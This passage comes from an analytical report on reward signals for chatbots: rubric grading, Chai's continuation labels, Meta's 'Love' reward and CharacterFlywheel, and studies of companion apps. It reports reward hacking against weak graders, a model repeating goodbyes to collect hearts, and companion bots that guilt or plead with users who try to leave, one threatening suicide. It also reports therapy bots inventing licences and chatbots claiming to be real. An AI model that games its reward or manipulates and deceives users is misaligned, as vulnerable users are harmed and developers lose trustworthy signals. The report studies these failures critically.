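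Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. OpenAI's contractors had agreed about as often when ranking InstructGPT's answers, although that was a different task. Clinicians who each called half the replies undesirable at random would have agreed half the time. Expert judgement gives the developer a better-informed signal, but it is not a consistent one, so someone at the company has to decide which view to follow when experts differ.

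User signals would be a poor substitute here. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though it warns that such rare events are hard to measure. These users' ratings would hardly change an average over all users, and someone with a delusion may well prefer a reply that confirms it. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that emerge over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without them.

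### How models exploit rubrics

A model trained on a rubric can raise its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes or by neglecting qualities the rubric does not mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, checked the results but was not used in training.

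To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues identified, every 25 training steps, the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these, weighted by points, that all three panel members considered unmet. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time.

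The pattern was the same on HealthBench. The medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

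A stronger grader did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when it judged the medical answers by the rubric, but preferred the model from before this training on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

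A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put more of their weight, 22.5%, on avoiding faults.

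This evidence is limited because the panel consists of models, which may share the graders' blind spots, and because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. They also did not vary the balance of criteria to test whether it caused the decline. Adding more negative criteria may not help, at least if models write them. Gunjal and colleagues found that the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without model-written pitfalls. They suspected that predicting a model's most important mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

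Other researchers have proposed ways to detect or limit the damage:

- Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so it could tell developers when to stop training without the expense of a panel.
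- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a grader known biases. This lets them observe when a model begins to exploit each one and test an automated agent that looks for the onset in training logs.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to a fixed list. It cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote.
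- *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

When part of an answer can be checked, developers can combine verifiable rewards with rubric rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions gave better results than using either alone.

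### Cost and real outcomes

Rubrics take a lot of expert time, because general criteria work poorly and each conversation needs its own list. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical test, argues that HealthBench's handwritten approach cannot scale across specialties and that the physicians gave no transparent reason for valuing one criterion above another. It generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics worked as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a good reference answer, which supports automation up to a point, but someone still has to supply that answer. The strong grader that reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' study also costs much more to run than the weak one.

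Even a perfect rubric would measure experts' opinions of a reply, not what happens to the patient. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compare this with medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied heavily on individual opinion and trials often measured blood values instead of survival. They argue that developers should train and test medical models on real treatment outcomes. Among the general medical models they surveyed, only small, non-language models trained solely on health records had used such data. Guidelines do not fully solve the problem, because they are summaries written by people and can hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

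Physicians bring some knowledge of outcomes to a rubric because, as Kaul and Khurshid point out, they spend years of clinical training watching how patients respond to treatment. A developer would also struggle to learn what a user did after a chat about symptoms or loneliness, and whether the reply made any difference. But expert approval does not establish that a reply helped. OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations count replies that met its definitions or satisfied clinicians, and do not measure whether users sought help, felt better or became less dependent on ChatGPT.

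## Continued chats and "Love" reactions as reward: Chai and Meta

Chai Research and Meta built rewards from what users do while they chat. Chai, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, described its method in March 2023. Meta described one for its Meta AI assistant in 2025.

Both companies argued that annotators were poor judges for their products. At Chai, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that contractors have to rank tens of thousands of answers per system and find it hard to judge how engaging they are. At Meta, Han and colleagues objected that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while everyday users have their own goals and values.

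Some academic work supports them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse and eye movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read models' answers on topics the workers had chosen. Reward models that saw only the text predicted the workers' preferences with about 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Readers' behaviour can therefore reveal preferences that a judge of the text would miss. The companies' case is strongest where enjoyment is the purpose, as in role-play, because the user is the best judge of whether a story was fun.

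### Chai: predicting whether the user carries on

Chai used a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland. For its labels, the company drew on 50 million partial conversations from the app. In a conversation with N chatbot replies, reply i received the label

y_i = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and y_i = 0 otherwise

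where K is the number of replies at the end that count as failures. With K = 1, every reply that the user answered counts as engaging and only the last one does not. With K = 2, a conversation of ten replies yields eight positive labels and two negative ones. Irvine and colleagues reasoned that users carry on when a reply interests them. But people also stop because dinner is ready or because they have what they came for, and the label treats these endings as failures too.

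The team tried two other signals. One was whether the user pressed a button to regenerate the reply, which they took as a sign of dissatisfaction. The other was a rating of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings hardly lengthened conversations.

The reward models were small networks based on GPT-2. Chai used them to choose between the chatbot's replies, not to retrain it. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the user the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues saw this method, called best-of-n sampling, as a step towards full reinforcement learning. Sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but writing them took four times as much computing power. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations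 by 3%.

In short A/B tests, a reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels lengthened the average conversation by 51%, compared with 21% for one trained on the same number of retry labels. Chai then ran a 30-day trial with new users. It compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
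| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations increased user retention the least. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. A reply can evidently prolong a conversation without making the user much more likely to return.

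The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by saying that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. But the version with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the 70% figure is not in the results. The text is visibly an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some numbers. The gains are also relative to a baseline that the paper does not give, so a 30% increase could mean that 13% of users returned instead of 10%, or 1.3% instead of 1%.

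Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked, how often they regenerated replies and whether they came back. They did not measure users' well-being or the safety of the replies, and they did not describe how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can distort an average, the team averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This excludes the users most likely to have become dependent.

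Chai acknowledged in a follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), that retention may not match what is truly of interest. It added the average time spent per visiting user, which also measures engagement. Evidence on well-being comes from a study of a similar app, Character.AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 of the app's American users and reached 439 of them again later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The survey cannot establish that companionship caused the lower well-being, and nearly two-thirds of the participants had dropped out.

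### Meta: predicting a heart

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to retention. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. People who already like the product may both leave hearts and return, so this does not show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

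The reward model, P[Love], is the classifier described earlier with thumbs and emoji. Meta trained it on a million replies, raising the share with hearts to 10% to provide enough positive examples. On new data, it scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. Its average score also predicted how the rate of hearts would change in live use, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chat model.

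However, P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also penalised some proper refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with "Love". Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from annotators' judgements and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward, P[Love], had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

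| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The hearts were counted in the live test, while the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts. The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

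The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model also learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. With a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1, but "bye" was already nearly three times as common, and one reply answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

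Han and colleagues' own figures show that the helpfulness score fell by 16% and safety violations rose, so it is hard to accept their description of the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. They considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthier balance.

The way Meta combined the rewards may have made it easier for the model to earn reward by adding needless goodbyes. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye on a P[Love] prompt may not have lowered the model's helpfulness score. Meta's researchers suggest rewarding predicted "Love" reactions only when the helpfulness score is also high. Meta later combined annotators' judgements and user signals in *CharacterFlywheel*, a larger pipeline for its AI characters.

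### What a continuation metric pays for

Goodbyes are scored in the opposite way under Chai's labels and Meta's hearts. At Chai, a friendly farewell from the chatbot receives a 0 because it is usually the last reply in a conversation. If the chatbot instead begs the user to stay and the user writes back, "I really do have to go," the plea receives a 1 when K = 1, because the user answered it. The label does not show whether the user replied out of interest, politeness or irritation. Irvine and colleagues did not examine replies to farewells, so it is unknown whether Chai's reward model learned to favour such pleas.

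In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by measuring how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Users did so in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a well-being app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so heavier users give an app more chances to try to keep them from leaving.

The team then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps, 200 times per app. Each time, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Emotional pressure appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies.

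The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint. The researchers defined manipulation broadly enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without trying to manipulate anyone.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

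| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is so large partly because people who received a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing afterwards. Even the most effective reply kept people only about 82 seconds longer than the neutral farewell did.

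Many people who kept writing after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were going, and in 43% the person answered politely. Some people were annoyed and sent replies such as "You can't stop me". All of these messages would count as continued conversation.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral farewell. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged at about 57, which weakens Chai's assumption that people talk for longer because they find the replies captivating. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity had less effect when people perceived an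 intent to manipulate them.

Tracking retention might discourage companies from using the crudest tactics. 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 for the grabbed arm and 70 for the plea of need, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The hint scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. If real users behaved as these people said they would, a company that tracked both conversation length and retention would have reason to drop the grabbed arm and the plea of need but keep the hint.

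The participants were paid members of the general public who talked to the chatbot once. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts a stronger effect on people who are attached to their companion, but this remains a hypothesis. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The interviewees described chatbots that coaxed them into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One chatbot threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

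### Training is one possible cause

The farewell study does not show that any company trained its chatbot to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues mention optimisation, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. The characters may also matter. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover might resist a goodbye whatever reward the developer had used.

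Chai's result also complicates the suspicion. The company had openly described rewarding continued conversation, yet its app had the lowest rate of emotional pressure among the five that used any. But the audit came about two years after Chai's paper, and the company may have changed its methods in between.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, infers that such manipulation is a design choice because none was found in Flourish. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid manipulation. But it is run by a public benefit corporation and has a single wellness companion, so it differs from most of the other apps in several ways, and comparing them cannot show why those apps manipulate users.

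Companies can also pursue engagement without changing the model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, reports that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Other apps send notifications or express worry when the user has been away. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare how the same chatbot answers goodbyes when trained with and without a continuation reward. Neither Irvine and colleagues nor De Freitas and colleagues made that comparison.

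## Meta's AI characters: annotators and user signals in one pipeline

People on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can chat with AI characters, including ones they create in a tool called AI Studio. Meta developed the model behind these characters through a process it calls CharacterFlywheel, which it described in March 2026. The company started from Llama 3.1, built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and opened the characters to the public in July 2024. The versions that users talked to had 70 billion parameters.

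Annotators and users both judged Meta's AI characters, so Meta could compare the two sources of feedback. It made annotators' choices the main training reward and gave users' reactions a smaller role. But the annotators were mainly judging which reply was more engaging, so both sources served the goal of engagement.

### Measuring engagement

Meta judged each version by two product metrics. Engagement breadth reflects how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth reflects how much the active users do:

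breadth = average over all users in the test of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total activity of active users / number of active users

Someone who chats on three days of a seven-day test contributes 3/7 to breadth. Depth is based on activity, and Meta's example is the number of messages a user sends. Meta published only relative changes, so a 4% gain in breadth could mean that the average user was active on 2.08 days a week instead of 2, or 0.52 instead of 0.5.

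Depth can mislead because it leaves out everyone who was inactive. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each, for a depth of 20. If a new version attracts ten more people who send five messages each, depth falls to 18.6, although nobody is writing less. Depth can also rise because a new version drives casual users away, or because a few very heavy users pull up the average.

In its A/B tests, Meta typically served the new version to 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, then compared the two groups over a week. A week-long test can show whether people come back, but not whether the novelty wears off or a habit becomes harmful.

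### The development cycle

Breadth and depth cannot train a model directly. They describe a week of use, and no formula links them to the network's parameters. Meta's researchers compare engagement to a landscape that they can only explore near the current model. A reward model estimates which direction leads uphill, training moves the model a short way in that direction, and an A/B test checks whether engagement really rose. After launch, one cycle went roughly as follows:

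1. Meta sampled conversations from users and from internal testers, and filtered them for safety and privacy.
2. Annotators compared possible replies. In some tasks they chatted with a character and chose between replies at each turn, while in others they judged replies to a fixed conversation.
3. Meta trained reward models on these choices. One type scored single replies and another compared pairs.
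4. The reward model selected the best of several candidate replies, and Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the selected replies if their scores were high enough. Larger models, with 405 billion parameters, supplied some of the candidates.
5. Meta fixed urgent safety and style problems with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It then used reinforcement learning to raise engagement.
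6. The new version went through automated tests, human comparisons and attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour before the A/B test.

Meta had to repeat the annotation because reward models quickly became outdated. When it tested a reward model on the next batch of preferences, collected a month or two later, the model picked the annotators' choice in only 56–62% of fixed conversations and 50–55% of interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%. Training on the new batch raised accuracy to 72–74% and 63–67%, respectively.

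Prompts also became less useful with age. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This gives companies a practical reason to keep collecting user conversations, even if they never train on thumbs-up ratings.

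Reinforcement learning optimized only the final reply in each conversation, so the model got no direct reward for a strategy that takes several turns, such as slowly building attachment. But such a strategy could still raise engagement in the week-long A/B test, which Meta used to help decide which version to keep.

### Why annotators' choices became the main reward

Meta also tried training reward models on user signals. One predicted whether a user would continue the chat within 10 minutes, and another whether the user would press thumbs-up. In a small study, their scores correlated strongly with those of the reward model trained on annotators' choices, and like that model, they gave successive versions higher scores. This suggests that annotators and users liked many of the same things.

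Even so, the researchers judged user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because a model could exploit four biases in them.

Users often gave feedback late, leaving a clarifying question unrated and pressing thumbs-up only when the concrete answer arrived. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, even when the character needed more information to answer well.

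Ratings also clustered at the end of conversations, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model learned to score these pleasantries highly, much as Meta's earlier reward for predicted "Love" reactions had trained its assistant to say goodbye. The researchers call this a form of sycophancy. The pleasantries don't deceive users, but the reward model rewarded them for satisfaction that came from the rest of the conversation.

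A third problem was that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. In a hypothetical case where 90% of role-play ratings and 60% of image-generation ratings are positive, a reward model could predict many ratings correctly by recognising the use, without learning what makes one reply better than another. It would look accurate on a mixed set of conversations but help little in choosing between two replies to the same message.

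Finally, earlier turns confounded the ratings. The reward models gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy before the last reply and too little to the reply itself, so a dull reply in a cheerful conversation could score higher than a good one in a tense conversation.

Annotators avoid much of this because they compare two replies to the same message, so neither reply benefits from differences in history or use. They can also judge a clarifying question that a user would have left unrated. Their choices are still noisy. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, a reward model that scored replies one at a time improved in accuracy from 67% to 71% with training. When measured against the choice of one randomly selected annotator, its accuracy stayed at about 59–60%. Meta concluded that individual choices were good enough for training but too inconsistent for measuring progress.

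Curated data had biases of its own. The reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this. Those comparisons and new fine-tuning examples reduced the share of replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. The reward model also gave longer conversations lower scores. The researchers first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, but this overrepresented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four, so they switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied most.

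Meta kept the user signals as additional scores for ranking candidate replies before fine-tuning. This leaves the biases in place but gives the model less room to exploit them. Users also had influence through the A/B tests.

### Results after launch

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement. The table compares each version with the one before it. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the new version's reply higher, first for conversations with internal testers and then for conversations with users.

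| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
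| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, with V8 falling short on one metric and V12 on the other. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both metrics by more than the statistical margin of error. If every gain had lasted, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Meta shows a similar upward trend in total engagement but cautions that model updates do not explain all of it.

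Some of the gains came from images rather than better conversation. V9 let users request images, and Meta credits this with a 1.7% increase in breadth, nearly all of that version's gain. V10 could add images without being asked, and Meta considers this the main reason for its improvement. The much larger gains in V11, V13 and V14 are better evidence for the training method, although each version changed several things at once.

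Despite the method's success, annotators preferred V7 to GPT-4o only 46.2% of the time in comparisons before launch. They preferred each new version to its predecessor by small margins, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%.

### The failure of V12

Based on the reward model for user conversations, V12 looked like the best version yet, with a win rate of 70.7%. On internal conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%, so the reward model there scored the previous version higher more often. The A/B test was consistent with the internal result. Breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error.

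Meta's researchers blamed over-optimisation. They said reinforcement learning had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model scored highly but could not judge reliably. The two win rates support this explanation, since a model that had become more engaging should have done well on both sets of conversations. But Meta did not rerun the training with less optimisation and everything else unchanged, so another difference between V11 and V12 could have contributed.

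The researchers cite V12 as one reason for not using user signals in reinforcement learning. Yet the win rates that exposed the failure came from reward models trained on annotators' preferences, so curated feedback had not protected Meta from over-optimisation. Annotators had judged the user conversations too, so "user traffic" refers to where the conversations came from, not who chose the better reply.

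After V12, Meta decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The researchers write that V13 to V15 stayed within this limit and that engagement recovered, but their results show that V14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user conversations. V14 also had the largest breadth gain of all. Its win rate was below the limit only on a second reward model, which compares pairs and gave 64.0%. V11 had also exceeded 65% before its successful A/B test.

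The ceiling is therefore a rule of thumb based on one failure. The gap between the win rate on user conversations and the internal win rate distinguishes V12 more clearly. It was 27 percentage points for V12, 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. Across all eight versions, the change in depth had almost no correlation with the win rate on user conversations (about 0.1) and a somewhat stronger one with the internal win rate (0.5), though eight versions are too few to establish a pattern.

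### How the characters' answers changed

A language model or a simple program counted several features of the replies on fixed sets of prompts. Meta did not measure every feature for every version, so the periods differ:

| Feature of replies | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 47.3% (V1) | 63.0% (V8) |
| Preachy tone | 26.9% (V3) | 18.6% (V6) |
| Violations of instructions | 26.6% (V2) | 5.8% (V8) |
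| False refusals, internal conversations | 19.6% (V1) | 14.6% (V15) |
| False refusals, user conversations | 48.8% (V9) | 20.4% (V15) |
| Contains emoji | 27.8% (V1) | 16.7% (V12) |

Replies became more positive, lectured users less and followed the character's instructions more closely. Meta's description of these trends does not always match its detailed results. For instance, Meta reports that false refusals (refusals to answer harmless requests) fell below 5% in user conversations. It also reports that emoji use jumped in V11 and V12, but the figures above show emoji use well below its starting level. Different test sets may explain the emoji discrepancy.

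Meta treated the jump in emoji as a side effect of aggressive optimisation and changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. It also tested whether the reward model was responsible by removing all emoji from replies before scoring them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so correcting the reward alone would not solve the problem.

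Stock phrases also spread, with "OMG" appearing in 4.1% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Meta removed such phrases from the training prompts and examples, which reduced them by 60% in live use.

The characters lost some skill at technical tasks. V7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model, and V14 recovered only to 58.7%. On a test of simple programming problems, Llama scored 86.0% and V14 scored 55.8%. V14 scored slightly above Llama on general knowledge. The company may have considered the technical losses acceptable because few people ask a fictional character to write code.

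### Effects on users that Meta did not report

None of the published measures covers sycophancy, emotional dependence or users' well-being. The researchers mention sycophancy only to explain why thumbs-up ratings made a poor reward. They knew of the wider concern, because they cite studies of emotional well-being and of harmful behaviour by companion chatbots.

Several changes that Meta counted as improvements would also occur if a character became more sycophantic. A character that agrees with everything the user says has a positive tone, rarely lectures and cooperates readily. The same changes could also come from removing pointless moralising. To tell these apart, Meta would have had to test how a character responds when users are wrong or describe plans that could hurt them.

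The safety results are similarly incomplete. Meta describes automatic filters on new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, along with human review of doubtful characters. It said it aimed to minimise both safety violations and false refusals, but it published figures only for false refusals. A model can reduce false refusals by recognising harmless requests better or by refusing less often overall, and readers cannot tell which happened without the rate of safety violations.

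Meta's A/B tests already gave it a good way to investigate effects on users. The tests assigned people at random to more and less engaging versions, so Meta could have surveyed both groups or compared how many people in each began chatting late into the night. It could also have tested whether reminders that a character is not real reduce engagement. An expert writing for Tech Policy Press argues that such reminders conflict with companies' interest in keeping people engaged.

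In September 2025, before Meta published its report, the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to Meta and five other companies about chatbots that act as companions. It asked what the companies had done to evaluate the chatbots' safety and limit harm to children and teenagers (Fortune, 2025). It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters (ETCentric, *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*). CharacterFlywheel explains in detail how Meta increased engagement, but not how the additional engagement affected users.

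### Independent reports on the characters' safety

In April 2025, about a month after Meta released V15, the technology news site 404 Media found therapy chatbots on AI Studio that invented licence numbers and credentials. It wrote that the chatbots did this to keep users talking, though the false credentials alone do not show why the chatbots invented them. It also described a Wall Street Journal investigation in which some AI Studio characters talked about sex with accounts registered to children. When 404 Media then tried to open AI Studio from accounts with a listed age under 18, it could no longer get in.

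The training may have contributed to the false credentials even if it never rewarded deception. Meta trained the model to stay in character, and the rate at which it broke character instructions fell by 78% between V2 and V8. If a user creates a character who is a licensed therapist, a model that follows this instruction may claim to have a licence. Meta's measure of instruction-following would not distinguish this from harmless role-play.

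Meta's written guidelines were also at fault. An internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Global News in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*.

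The document ran to more than 200 pages. It told staff and contractors which behaviour to accept when building and training Meta's chatbots, according to Reuters, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. It is not known whether CharacterFlywheel's annotators worked from the document. But an annotator who followed such rules would have approved replies that most parents would find appalling, and agreement between annotators would not have revealed the problem. In a letter, Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only after the press made them public.

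Later that month, Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that rates media for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI covering both the ordinary assistant and the companion characters, and advised that nobody under 18 should use either. Its testers found that the chatbots misled teenagers by claiming to be real and readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. The organisation acknowledged that Meta AI sometimes responded to distress with appropriate concern, but found that it did not reliably provide information about crisis services, even when a teenager explicitly described self-harm. Such tests show that these failures are possible, but do not measure how often they happen to ordinary users.

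Court documents from New Mexico suggest that some Meta employees recognised the risk. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. The filing also indicates that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that a Meta spokesman called the state's account inaccurate and selective.

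None of these reports compares versions trained with more and less emphasis on engagement, so they cannot show that engagement training caused the failures. Permissive rules, user-written characters and weak filters could have caused the failures without it.

Meta has responded mainly by restricting teenagers' access. In October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to switch off their children's private chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a revised version was ready (The Decoder, *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*). Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. In July, Meta introduced alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI tools (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*).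 Since October 2026, parents have also been able to see the topics of their children's chats in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

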